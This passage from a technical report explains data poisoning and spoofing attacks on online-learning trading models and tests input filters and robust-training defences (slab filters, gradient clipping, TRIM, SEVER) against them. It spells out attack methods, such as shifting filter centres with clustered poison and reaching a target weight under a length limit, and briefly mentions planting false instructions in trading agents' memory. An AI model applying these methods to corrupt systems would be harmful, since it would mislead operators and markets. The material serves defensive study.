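This version runs from 0 to 1. If the five best levels hold 2,000 shares to buy and 3,000 to sell, and every level has the same weight, the value is 0.4. A false buy order for 3,000 shares at the fourth level raises it to 0.625. Fabre and Challet report that an earlier study estimated the weights from market data and found that they did not decrease steadily with distance, so a distant order may move the price more than a near one. Using more of the book gives a model more information, but that information includes orders that are safer for a spoofer to place.

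A floor and a cap don't stop this, because both order-book measures already have natural limits and the false orders in the examples produce ordinary values well inside them. Those limits only make each additional false share less effective. In the first example, a false order for 1,000 shares raises the imbalance to 0.4, and one for 10,000 shares raises it to 0.89.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market with 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten who used its imbalance to predict short-term price moves. Over 1,160 simulated trading days with different spoofing settings, false orders also reduced the profits of these ten traders. Larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit, but placing them at the third price level or the eighth made no difference.

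It is hard to tell how common spoofing is, because a false order looks like a genuine one until its owner cancels it, and honest traders cancel orders too. Fabre and Challet trained a neural network to predict price moves on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and used it to calculate whether each new order could have earned a spoofer a profit. Over four days in December 2024, 31% of large orders could have done so, though the calculation can't show how many were meant as spoofs.

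### Misleading a finished model and poisoning its next update

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) studied the use of false orders against models that had finished training. The models used 60 seconds of order-book data to predict whether a share price would rise, fall or stay about level over the next ten seconds. The researchers trained them on 16 days of data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia and tested them on four more days. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, which is normal for a task this difficult, while guessing would be right 33% of the time.

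Each model received a single series of numbers, the average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. The attacker could add shares at those prices but could not change the prices. The average therefore always stayed between the lowest and highest of the 20 prices, which acted as a natural floor and cap. Goldblum and colleagues found that the attacker could still do damage within this range. On historical data, their attack algorithm also rediscovered spoofing strategies that human traders had used before the United States banned the practice in 2010.

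These attacks don't change the weights, so the model works normally once the false orders leave its input. In poisoning, the false data also becomes a training example and changes the weights. The one-weight model from the first section shows the difference. Let x be the imbalance and y the price change over the next second, in cents, and suppose genuine orders follow y = 2x. The true imbalance is −0.2, so the price should fall by 0.4 cents. A false order makes the imbalance look like 0.4, so the model predicts a rise of 0.8 cents. If the model has finished training, its prediction is wrong by 1.2 cents until the false order leaves the book.

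If the model is still learning, the effect depends on what the price does next, because the label is the price change, which the attacker can't directly choose. Suppose other traders ignore the false order and the price falls by 0.4 cents. The model then learns from the example (0.4, −0.4). With a learning rate of 0.01, this moves the weight only from 2 to 1.995. But if one example in ten looks like this and the rest are clean examples with an imbalance of 0.4 or −0.4, the weight settles at 1.7, and the model underestimates the effect of every genuine imbalance by 15%.

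In one sense the model has learned correctly, because imbalance is a less reliable signal while the false orders continue. Once they stop, the model's weight on imbalance is too low until clean examples correct it. In theory, a competitor could use false orders to lower that weight in a rival's model, then stop and trade on imbalance while the rival underrates it.

Suppose instead that the false order makes other traders rush to buy, and the price rises by 0.8 cents. The example is (0.4, 0.8), which fits the rule exactly, so the weight doesn't change. Successful spoofing therefore produces data that fit the relationship it exploits. A check on the model's accuracy would show no error, because the prediction was correct.

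### A capped feature in a calm and a volatile market

Caps are more useful for features without natural limits, such as the number of shares in the book or the recent price trend. For example, a model might predict the next price change from the trend over the past ten seconds, with both measured in basis points (hundredths of a percent). In the clean data, the next price change is on average half the trend, so the correct weight is 0.5. In a calm market, the trend is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the operator sets the floor and cap at three standard deviations, or −6 and 6.

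These limits protect the weight from gross errors, as the cap did in the first section. But then the market becomes volatile and the standard deviation rises to 10, while the relationship between the trend and the next price change stays the same.

| | Calm market | Volatile market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the trend | 2 | 10 |
| Clean values outside −6 to 6 | 0.3% | 55% |
| Example of a trend | −3 | −30 |
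| Value after clipping | −3 | −6 |
| Prediction with the correct weight of 0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Actual price change | −1.5 | −15 |
| Weight after long training on clipped values | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The cap now alters more than half of the clean data and makes the model underestimate large moves. The model then tries to compensate. After the last example it has learned from a trend of −6 followed by a fall of 15, and its weight jumps from 0.5 to 1.22. If c(x) is the clipped trend and E stands for the average over many examples, the weight that gives the smallest squared error is

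0.5 × E[x·c(x)] / E[c(x)²]

which for these numbers is 0.5 × 45.1/24.9, or about 0.91. When the market calms down, the model overestimates ordinary moves by about 80% until it relearns the old weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, it takes about 17 examples to undo half of the error.

A filter with the same limits would leave the weight at 0.5 but discard 55% of the clean examples in the volatile market. If the model had five such features and they were independent, the filter would discard 98%. Trading features usually move together, which reduces the loss, but the firms in AFM's survey had hundreds of features.

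The operator could adjust the limits to recent volatility. Limits of three times the new standard deviation would be −30 and 30, so the trend of −30 would reach the model unclipped. But such limits lag behind a sudden change, and an attacker who can make prices swing can widen them before sending the poisoned examples.

Fabre and Challet found that extreme values could make weight updates unstable, so they compressed each feature x with a Box-Cox transformation, (x^λ − 1)/λ, choosing the exponent λ from the training data. With λ = 0.5, a value of 100 becomes 18 and a value of 10,000 becomes 198. Unlike clipping, this keeps large values distinct from one another. But the result has no upper limit, so the transformation restrains an attacker less than a cap does. To remove noise, they also filtered out orders worth less than $50 and orders more than 20% away from the mid price.

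### When oil prices fell below zero

On 20 April 2020, the main US crude oil futures contract for delivery in May settled at −$37.63 a barrel. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later delivery, and a negative price means that the seller pays the buyer to take the contract. Much software assumed that prices could not fall below zero. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's order *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) describes the consequences at one broker, which agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings. The case involved ordinary trading software and no learning system, attack or poisoned data, but it shows that setting a price floor in the wrong place can cost money.

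The broker's price feed treated negative prices for two oil contracts as errors and filtered them out. Customers could not see the true price, enter orders at negative prices or close positions that were losing money. The system that values customer accounts received no negative prices either, so it overstated the value of the accounts of customers who had bet on a rise. The broker's software normally sells positions automatically when an account can no longer cover its losses, but it did not attempt to sell these because the accounts appeared to have enough money to cover their losses.

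A second limit failed in the software that set margin, the deposit a customer must have to cover possible losses on an open position. The broker usually required $8,462.50 for one of the contracts, but the software capped the requirement at the contract's current value. This would make sense if prices could not go below zero, because a buyer could then never lose more than the contract was worth. As the price fell towards zero, each contract became riskier, but the required deposit fell too, so customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the usual rule allowed.

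The exchange operator, CME Group, sent out notices about possible negative prices from 3 April, which gave the broker 17 days to prepare. A floor of zero had been a reasonable assumption for oil futures. The broker had begun to write and test the changes needed to remove it, but had not put them into service in time. It estimated that its customers lost more than $82.57 million, and it compensated 272 of them. The CFTC also imposed a penalty of $1.75 million.

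An online learner fed by the same software would have received no examples from the period when prices were negative, the most extreme event in its market. If the software had clipped the prices at zero instead, the learner's data would have shown the price stopping there, when it actually fell another $37.63.

### Poisoned data as a market-wide risk

AFM returned to the subject in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), which it published on 13 April 2026, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). This time AFM lists "poisoned data as a systemic risk for capital markets" as a separate entry, one of three risks that affect every stage of trading. AFM describes the study as exploratory.

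AFM starts with models that keep learning from new data after deployment. Attackers can poison the training data, change its labels, or feed false signals to a model in use. AFM treats these as one risk, although only attacks on training change the model's weights. It then argues that markets are so fast and closely connected that a single attack could set off a chain reaction within seconds. Firms have also begun to use data from outside the exchanges, such as social media posts and satellite images, much of it from unregulated sources. AFM cites a 2024 survey in which 43% of investment managers said they already used AI to bring such data into their models.

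External data is cheaper to poison than an order book, because a false order can lead to an unwanted trade, while a false post on a public forum is almost free. Firms that learn from the same data can also make the same errors, which don't cancel out. Suppose that 25 equally large firms each misjudge a price by about 10 cents. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average error is only about 2 cents. If all 25 models learned the same error from one poisoned source, the average error stays at about 10 cents, and every firm trades in the same direction.

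AFM cites no documented case of an attacker poisoning a trading model's training data. To support the risk, it cites an analysis of 680 million citations by AI systems, which showed that the systems often rely on unverified platforms such as Reddit. Attackers could exploit that reliance, but the analysis doesn't show that any have. AFM also describes an attack, carried out in a research study, that planted false instructions in the stored memory of cryptocurrency trading agents. Its effect persisted, as in poisoning, but it altered the agents' records rather than their weights.

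The report describes a real event under a separate risk, that many firms rely on the same sources. In April 2025, an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, and it fell back before the White House denied the claim. AFM says that trading models picked up the rumour and amplified it, but does not separate their share of the swing from that of human traders. Although the event is good evidence that false information can move a market quickly, it is weak evidence of poisoning, because AFM does not claim that the post was meant to deceive models or that any model learned something false from it.

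AFM rates its risks on a chart of likelihood against potential impact, with one area marked as high risk. The written report gives no figures for the likelihood or impact of poisoned data, and explains its place on the chart only with a general reference to AFM's analytical framework. The report does call data poisoning and the manipulation of live inputs among the most critical threats to reliable AI. AFM's Dutch factsheet, *AI op de kapitaalmarkten*, labels the same risk "onjuiste data" (incorrect data), which would also include honest mistakes.

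The report also describes current trading models as systems that learn in real time and links this description to the 2023 study. But that study found only that firms update their models regularly. These firms' exposure to data poisoning depends partly on how often they update their models and what checks they run on new data, and AFM has published no figures on either.

AFM's proposals are mostly about supervision and law, and it does not recommend particular input limits or filters. It suggests that surveillance under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation should expand to cover manipulated data as well as suspicious trades. The regulation already prohibits "any other behaviour" that gives false signals about prices, and AFM thinks regulators may need to reinterpret this phrase to cover poisoned datasets. It also wants firms that use self-learning models to execute trades to record each model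 version, its retraining history and any interventions. Firms would also need these records to roll back a model after a poisoned update.

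## Four input filters tested against an attacker who knows them

A floor and a cap apply to each input value separately, so an example can satisfy both for every value and still be unusual as a whole, or have a label that doesn't fit it. Some filters therefore check the whole example. Wang and colleagues analysed four of them, assuming the strongest attacker described in the first section, who knows the filter's thresholds and sends only examples that it accepts.

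Their learner is a logistic regression classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes labelled +1 and −1. It multiplies each input value by its weight and adds up the results, a sum written w·x. If the sum is positive it predicts +1, and if it is negative it predicts −1. Each example then changes the weights by this rule:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η yₜxₜ / (1 + exp(yₜ wₜ·xₜ))

Dividing by 1 + exp(y w·x) is the same as multiplying by the probability the model assigned to the wrong label. An example the model already classifies correctly with confidence barely moves the weights, while one it gets badly wrong moves them by almost η times x. The step can never be larger than that, but in the regression models of the earlier sections an attacker could make it as large as they liked by choosing an extreme label.

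### What each filter lets through

The length of an input x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The class centres μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the clean inputs labelled +1 and −1, and μ_y is the centre for the example's own label. The operator sets the thresholds R and τ.

- The length limit, or L2 norm filter, accepts an example if ‖x‖ ≤ R.
- Trusted labelling accepts inputs from anyone within the same length limit, but an annotator whom the operator trusts supplies the label. If g(x) is the annotator's label, the permitted examples have ‖x‖ ≤ R and y = g(x).
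- The centroid-distance filter accepts an example if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ, so it must lie close to the centre of its class.
- The slab filter accepts an example if |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ. It measures how far the input lies from its centre along the line between the two centres, and ignores every other direction.

The last two filters also keep the length limit. The operator calculates the centres from clean examples collected before the stream starts. The attacker knows the centres but can't change them.

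Suppose each input has two coordinates, and the centres of the +1 and −1 classes are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). An attacker sends the input (2, 5) with the label +1. Its length is 5.4 and it lies 5 away from its centre, so a strict length limit or centroid-distance filter would discard it. But it differs from its centre only in the second coordinate, and the line between the centres runs along the first. Its slab score is therefore zero, and the slab filter accepts it at any threshold.

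### When an attacker can reach a chosen model

The attacker wants the weights to end at a target, w*. Whether this is possible depends on the shape of the permitted set. The example (x, −1) changes the weights in the same way as (−x, +1), so Wang and colleagues convert every example labelled −1 to the second form. All labels are then +1, and each example moves the weights in the direction of its input. The final weights are the starting weights plus a sum of permitted inputs, each multiplied by a positive number.

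In the two-input example, the rewritten clean examples of both classes cluster around (2, 0), so they push the weights to the right. The weights start at zero, and the attacker wants to push them left to (−1, 0), where they would misclassify nearly every clean example.

Poisoning is fast if the permitted set contains a short line from the origin, where all inputs are zero, in the direction the attacker wants to push. The attacker can then send longer inputs from this line for large steps and shorter ones for small steps.

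An attacker cannot make permitted inputs add up to a push in a chosen direction if those inputs all lie inside a convex region that has no point in that direction. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Any weighted average of points in the region is therefore also in the region. Adding inputs in positive amounts gives a positive multiple of such an average, so the sum points in the same direction as some point in the region. For instance, if every permitted input has a positive first value, every sum of them does too, and the attacker cannot push left however many inputs they send.

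The remaining case is a permitted set that has points in the right direction but none near the origin. Wang and colleagues use a model with a single weight to show that the attack can then be quick, slow or impossible. The weight starts at 0.5, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 1. If the attacker may send any input up to 10, one example with x ≈ 1.63 reaches the target. If the filter accepts only x = 10, the attacker needs at least eight examples, and if it accepts only x = 20, at least 551. These larger inputs move the weight less because the model already classifies them with great confidence. If the filter accepts only x = 2.5, the first example takes the weight to about 1.06 and later ones push it further past the target, so the attacker can never hit the target exactly.

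An attacker who ends at 1.06 instead of 1 has nearly succeeded. The impossibility proofs rule out only one exact target and don't limit the harm that other reachable models could do.

### Why a length limit always leaves a route

A length limit permits every input within a distance R of the origin. This set contains a short line in every direction, so poisoning is always in the fast case. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker can bring the weights within a distance ε* of the target with a number of examples that grows only as

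C log(‖w*‖/ε*)

where C depends on the length limit and the learning rate. The attacker aims each example straight from the current weights to the target, which shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed percentage every time.

In the one-weight regression model from the first section, the weight is 2, the cap is 3 and the learning rate is 0.01. An attacker who wants a weight of −2 sends x = 3 with the label −6, which is what a model with that weight would predict. Each copy multiplies the weight's distance from the target by 0.91. It takes 40 copies to get within 0.1 of the target, 64 to get within 0.01 and 88 to get within 0.001, so each additional decimal place takes only 24 more copies.

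A tighter limit R slows the attack. With a limit of 1, the attacker would need 368 copies to get within 0.1. In the theorem for logistic regression, C grows roughly in proportion to 1/R when R is small, so halving the limit about doubles the attacker's work. But the limit also discards every clean example longer than R, and the attack remains possible however small R is.

The theorem covers a filter that discards long inputs. It also seems to apply to clipping, although this is an inference and not part of the proof. If the operator clips every input value to between −1 and 1, any input of length 1 or less passes through unchanged, so the attacker can send the same examples they would send against a length limit of 1, with the same effect. Clipping may have distorted earlier clean examples, but this changes only the starting weights, and the attack works from any starting weights.

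Wang and Chaudhuri clipped inputs to this same range, −1 to 1, in their experiments. Their attacks stayed inside the range and still did severe damage on two image datasets and one spam email dataset. The only dataset on which the attacks had much less effect was an artificial one with two inputs.

The inference requires a floor below zero and a cap above zero, so that the filter allows small inputs in every direction. This condition usually holds when engineers rescale each input to have an average of zero. If an input must lie between 5 and 10, the attacker can still push its weight up or down by choosing the label, but only in large steps, and the theorem no longer guarantees a fast attack.

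The theorem also describes the model at the moment the attack ends, and clean examples that arrive afterwards begin to correct it. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no version of the model depends heavily on a few examples, such as predicting with the average of all the weights from the second half of the stream so far. They expected such a model to be harder to attack but left testing this to future work.

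### How the other three filters can stop the attack

The centroid-distance filter can block this attack if its threshold is small enough. In the two-input example, the filter permits inputs within a disc around (2, 0). If the threshold is 2 or less, the disc contains no points to the left of the origin, and the attacker cannot push the weights to (−1, 0). A larger threshold admits the origin and some points to its left, which makes poisoning fast.

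The slab filter also changes from one case to the other at a distance of 2, measured along the line between the centres. (The formula multiplies this by the distance between the centres, 4, so the threshold τ is 8.) The important difference between the two filters is how many clean examples they discard at that setting.

Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. An example's distance from the centre tends to grow with the number of inputs, because each one adds some variation, but its distance along any one line does not. The table shows the share of clean examples that each filter keeps when its threshold is just tight enough to make this attack impossible.

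| Number of inputs | Centroid-distance filter | Slab filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 95% |
| 9 | 9% | 95% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 95% |
| 784 | almost 0% | 95% |

With 784 independent inputs, a typical clean example lies 28 away from its centre, so a centroid-distance filter with a threshold of 2 would discard everything. The effect is usually less extreme in real data because the inputs are not independent. Neighbouring pixels in an image, for example, tend to be alike.

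The slab filter achieves this by ignoring most of the ways an example can be unusual. It blocks an attacker who wants to reverse the model along the line between the centres, but the proof covers only that kind of target. An attacker who wants the model to put weight on an irrelevant input may still succeed.

Trusted labelling can fail even when every label is correct. If the true label in the two-input example is +1 whenever the first input is above 0, correct labels always push the weights to the right and the attack is impossible. But if the true dividing line is at 1, the input (0.5, 0) correctly has the label −1 and pushes the weights left. An attacker who sends only inputs like this one, all correctly labelled, can reach (−1, 0) quickly. This works because the model can only draw a dividing line through the origin. Adding a constant term would solve the problem here, though other mismatches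 between the model and the true labels could allow similar attacks.

### Experiments on four datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the length limit, the centroid-distance filter and the slab filter on real data. They left out trusted labelling because they had no suitable annotator for these tasks.

| Task | Inputs | Clean examples used to set up the filters | Clean training examples | Poisoned examples added at the end |
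|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 9 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 (MNIST) | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Pictures of bags and sandals (Fashion-MNIST) | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |

In the first set of tests, the attacker waited until the clean data had passed and then tried to flip the sign of every weight in the model. Three attacks designed for streams came close to this target in most cases when the thresholds were loose. On the film reviews and both image tasks, the attacker needed no more than 2% of the stream to do this.

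Stricter thresholds weakened the attacks, which failed in the range where the theory rules them out. The slab filter had the widest safe range and could make the attack impossible while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The length limit had no safe range, as the theorem predicts, but very strict limits slowed the attacker so much that the available examples ran out before the attack could succeed. At a higher learning rate of 1, the attack succeeded under some of these strict limits too.

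The second set of tests was closer to a live service. The stream had 400 examples for the medical data and 1,000 for the other datasets, and the attacker supplied a tenth of them, at random positions. The researchers set the filter thresholds to keep 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the clean data and counted how many clean examples the model misclassified during the stream.

The slab filter gave the best results on all four datasets. The length limit generally gave the worst, though the centroid-distance filter did no better on the film reviews. The slab filter kept the error rate low even when the attacker's share rose to 20%. On the film reviews, the weaker filters let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples.

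Error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters discarded so much clean data that the model learned too slowly, and looser ones let poisoning proceed too fast. Even the best settings lose a lot of clean data, with a false positive rate of 10% to 30%. As with the range check in KX's library, this loss also raises the poisoned share of the remaining data. If the filter removes no poison, discarding 30% of the clean examples raises a poisoned share of 10% to about 14%.

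The slab filter's lead may partly reflect the attacker's aim. Reversing the whole model largely means reversing it along the line between the class centres, the direction this filter checks. Wang and colleagues left neural networks, backdoors and attacks on single chosen inputs for later work. The second set of tests used general-purpose attacks because the existing methods were too slow or required knowledge of the stream's future data, so a more determined attacker might do better.

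### When poisoning is faster than learning

The two artificial tasks from the first section help explain why the same filter protects one dataset and fails on another. Both use a length limit of 1, the strictest limit that doesn't discard all the clean data.

The first task has a single weight, and the model is right whenever this weight is positive. When the weight is zero or negative, a clean example raises it by at least 0.5 and a poisoned one lowers it by at most 0.5. A clean example therefore always offsets a poisoned one, so the attacker can cause at most one error per poisoned example.

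The second task has 10,000 weights, and each clean example teaches the model about only one of them and raises the sum of all the weights by at most about 0.52. The attacker spreads an input of length 1 over 1,000 weights that are not yet negative, with a value of about −0.032 for each. Together, these values lower the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, and the ten clean examples between two attacks can restore only 5.2 of this. The attacker can therefore keep most of the weights negative for most of the stream.

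The poisoned and clean inputs in the second task have the same length, so no length limit can separate them. A slab filter could separate them if the operator knows the exact centres, because every clean example would then have a slab score of zero and every poisoned example a higher score. An attacker who knew about the slab filter would choose other examples, but those examples would have to fall within the narrower set it permits.

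The filters therefore help most on tasks with few features and well-separated classes. When a task has many features that each appear rarely, such as individual words, one poisoned example can cancel the effect of many clean ones.

### What happens if the filter learns from poisoned data

All these results assume that the operator set up the filter on clean data. Many operators have no dataset that is certain to be clean, so they calculate the centres from whatever data has arrived. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much difference this makes. Their study is offline, so the learner receives the complete dataset, filters it, and finds the weights that best fit the remaining examples.

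They first gave the filter the true centres, which no real operator would know exactly, and combined the slab with a limit on the distance to the centre. They then calculated an upper bound on the error that any attacker could cause. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example that the current model gets most wrong, adds it to the poison and updates the model. This produces a strong attack as well as the bound. The bound is approximate because it relies on two assumptions: that errors on the training data resemble errors on new data, and that discarding some clean outliers does little harm.

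For telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, the upper bound on error was 7%, even when the attacker added 30% as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones (23% of the combined dataset). No attack tested caused more than 4% error. For telling images of dogs from images of fish, the bound was 10%.

The researchers then let the filter calculate its centres from the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The same amount of poison now raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, and on the dogs and fish from 1% to 22%. The attacker had moved the centres, which rotated the slab and let in examples that the original filter would have discarded.

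In the two-input example, 500 clean points lie around each of the centres (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The attacker adds 300 copies of the input (−6, 4.62) with the label +1. This point is beyond the centre of the other class. Measured along the line between the true centres, it is 8 away from the +1 centre, so any sensible slab filter would discard it.

But the 300 copies move the average of the positive class from (2, 0) to about (−1, 1.73). This turns the line between the centres by 60 degrees and gives the poisoned point a slab score of zero, so a filter that learned from this data would accept all 300 copies. The point's distance from the centre also falls from 9.2 to 5.8. In a dataset with hundreds of inputs, where clean examples are often much further away than that, a centroid-distance filter would probably accept it too.

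The attack needs a lot of poison. With only 30 copies, the point still lies 7.2 away along the line and the filter catches it. Steinhardt and colleagues likewise found that both image tasks remained safe when the attacker added 5% or less, even if the filter learned from the poisoned data. This suggests protecting a streaming system's first batch of data with particular care, since poison can make up a much larger share of a small early sample than of the whole stream. Recalculating the centres during operation would keep them up to date, but it would also give the attacker continuing chances to move them.

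Even an uncorrupted filter, which uses the true centres, doesn't protect every task. On the film reviews, this time with a separate input for each of 89,527 words, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the set of points the filter accepts without moving the two classes further apart.

### Attacks that pass five different filters

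Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks that could get past a filter even if the attacker didn't know which one the operator had chosen. This study is also offline. It tested five filters, each of which learned from the poisoned data and discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two were the centroid-distance and slab filters. Of the other three, one discarded examples that a first model fitted badly, one discarded those far from their nearest neighbours, and one discarded those that did not follow the main patterns of variation in the data.

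The researchers tested each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error against all five. The table gives the results when the attacker added 3% poisoned data.

| Task | Inputs | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Spam emails (Enron) | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
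| Film reviews (IMDB) | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

The attacks work because most filters look for isolated examples. If the attacker puts many poisoned examples in nearly the same place, each has close neighbours and looks normal. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier with two classes and a fixed, convex permitted set, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned examples can produce the same model with just two distinct ones, one for each class, repeated as often as necessary. Deleting duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

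The centroid-distance and slab filters are harder to manipulate this way because a small amount of poison barely moves an average. The attacker instead searches for the most harmful examples that stay within the filters' limits. One of the attacks took only 27 seconds on two processor cores to find examples that raised the spam filter's error to 17%.

The slab filter still lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset where the researchers measured its effect, though a few points were far from enough on the spam emails. On the digits, removing the filter from the defences allowed an attacker with only 1% poisoned data to raise the error to 4%.

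One test was closer to online learning. The attacker prepared the poison for a learner that finds the best possible fit, but the learner instead made a single pass through the spam data, updating once on each example. The attacks remained effective against four of the five filters. The fifth, which discards examples the model fits badly, greatly reduced the damage because the attacker had predicted the wrong final model and the poison did not fit the actual one well.

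Wang and colleagues adapted one of these attacks to their own streams and found it ineffective. They attributed this to the attack not accounting for the order of the data. The two results are hard to compare because the attackers had different aims and the spam data has 5,116 inputs, while the streams had between 9 and 784.

An online learner could filter out badly fitted examples with little extra computation, since it already calculates the error on each example. However, this filter would be a poor choice for a stream that drifts, because the old model fits the new clean examples worst.

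## Limiting how far one example can move the model

The filters in the previous section assess an example largely by its input. In regression, the damage can instead come from the label, also called the target value, as the unchecked labels in KX's library showed. The defences in this section therefore examine how much each example would change the weights, and either limit that change or remove examples whose effect looks suspicious.

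A small dataset has four clean examples, (1, 2.1), (2, 3.9), (3, 6.1) and (4, 7.9), which roughly follow y = 2x. The one-weight model that fits them best has a weight of 1.99. If an attacker adds the example (3, −10), the best-fitting weight drops to 0.76. No check on inputs would catch this example, because its input lies in the middle of the clean range.

Each example moves the weight in proportion to its gradient, (wx − y)x. At the correct weight, no clean example has a gradient larger than 0.4, but the attacker's example has a gradient of 48.

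### Huber loss and gradient clipping

The squared error lets a single example pull without limit, because the pull grows with the error. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a loss that is squared for small errors and grows only in a straight line for large ones. If r = wx − y is the error and δ is a threshold that the operator chooses, the Huber loss is

½r² if |r| ≤ δ

δ|r| − ½δ² if |r| > δ

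The gradient of the Huber loss is rx for small errors and δx or −δx for large ones, where r is the error and x is the input. Using this loss is therefore equivalent to clipping the error to the range −δ to δ before each update. With δ = 1, the size of the bad example's gradient falls from 48 to 3, and the best-fitting weight is 1.89. A target of −10 million would have the same effect as −10. The weight doesn't return to 1.99 because the bad example still has some influence.

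The Huber loss limits the error but not the input that multiplies it. In the one-weight stream from the first section, with a learning rate of 0.01, the example (100, 0) would still move the weight from 2 to 1 in one step. Gradient clipping limits the whole product. If g is the gradient, ‖g‖ its length and G the limit, the learner replaces g with

g × min(1, G/‖g‖)

Gradient clipping keeps the direction of the gradient and limits its length to G. With learning rate η, no example can then move the weights further than ηG, and k poisoned examples can move them at most kηG. If the learner makes many small passes over the small dataset, a limit of 10 brings the weight to about 1.66, and a limit of 4 brings it to about 1.86.

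When a learner updates on small batches, clipping each example's gradient limits the effect of a poisoned example more than clipping only the batch average. Suppose nine clean examples have gradients of −1 and a poisoned one has a gradient of 1,000. The average is 99.1, and clipping it to 10 still moves the model in the attacker's direction by the largest step the limit allows. Clipping each gradient to 10 before averaging gives an average of 0.1.

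When each example is clipped, an attacker can still send many examples that push the model in the same direction. Pang and colleagues found that gradient clipping was not enough to stop their attack on a data stream.

### Removing large errors and suspicious gradients

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, introduced TRIM, a defence that removes the examples with the largest errors altogether. It works on a finished dataset of N examples, and the operator must tell it how many of them are poisoned. If n examples remain after subtracting that number, TRIM looks for the weights and the set of n examples that together give the smallest loss:

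1. It fits the model to n examples chosen at random.
2. It calculates the error on all N examples and keeps the n with the smallest errors.
3. It fits the model to those, and repeats the second step until the loss stops changing.

On the small dataset, TRIM might start with a set that includes the attacker's example and leaves out (4, 7.9). The first fit is very poor, with a weight of −0.08. But the attacker's example still has the largest error, 9.8 compared with 8.2 for the omitted clean example, so TRIM swaps the two and gets a weight of 1.99. All five possible starting sets lead to this result.

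Jagielski and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds no matter how the attacker chooses the poisoned examples. If there are α poisoned examples for every clean one, and α is below 1, the best solution to TRIM's optimization problem fits at least a share 1 − α of the clean examples well. For ordinary least squares, its average squared error on those examples is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error of a model trained on only clean data. With one poisoned example for every five clean ones, this factor is 1.25. The guarantee covers only the best solution, though, and TRIM may stop at a worse one.

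TRIM was tested on poisoned data about house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. At a poisoning rate of 20%, poisoning changed one undefended model's recommended dose by 139% for the median patient. On the house prices, it raised another undefended model's error 60-fold, and using the Huber loss made that error 3.28 times worse. TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in every case.

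These results depend on a good estimate of the number of poisoned examples. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested TRIM with estimates between 0% and 10%. Estimates that were too low raised the error by leaving poison in the data, and estimates that were too high raised it by removing clean examples along with the structure they contained.

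The size of an error or gradient can also be a poor clue when a model has many weights. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, argued that poison must do two things to have much effect: its gradients must be large, and they must point systematically in one direction. Their method, SEVER, looks for that direction. It fits the model, calculates the gradient gᵢ of each example and subtracts the average gradient ḡ. It then finds the direction v in which the remaining gradients vary most, known as the top singular vector, and gives each example the score

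((gᵢ − ḡ)·v)²

SEVER removes the examples with the highest scores, fits the model again and repeats. A model with a single weight has only one gradient direction, so the score is the squared gradient. At the poisoned weight of 0.76, the clean gradients in the small dataset lie between −19.4 and −1.3 and the attacker's is 36.9, so SEVER removes the attacker's example.

Direction matters more in a model with, for example, 500 weights. Suppose the clean gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so their typical length is 22. The attacker controls a tenth of the data and sends examples whose gradients all have length 10 and point the same way. A limit on length would affect the clean examples first, because their gradients are longer. Along the direction the poisoned gradients share, the poisoned examples score 100, while the clean ones score about 2.

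Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that SEVER's error depends on the poisoned share but not on the number of weights, provided that the clean gradients don't vary too much in any direction. They tested it on two real tasks:

| Task | Poison added | Error without poison | Error with SEVER | Error with other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails (misclassified) | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
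| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

The spam attacks came from an algorithm that Koh and colleagues designed to evade several filters at once. With 3% poisoned data, SEVER's error rose to 13.5% in the worst case because some poisoned emails were classified correctly at first and so had no gradient. SEVER could detect these only after it had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error on the most damaging attacks to at most 7.4%.

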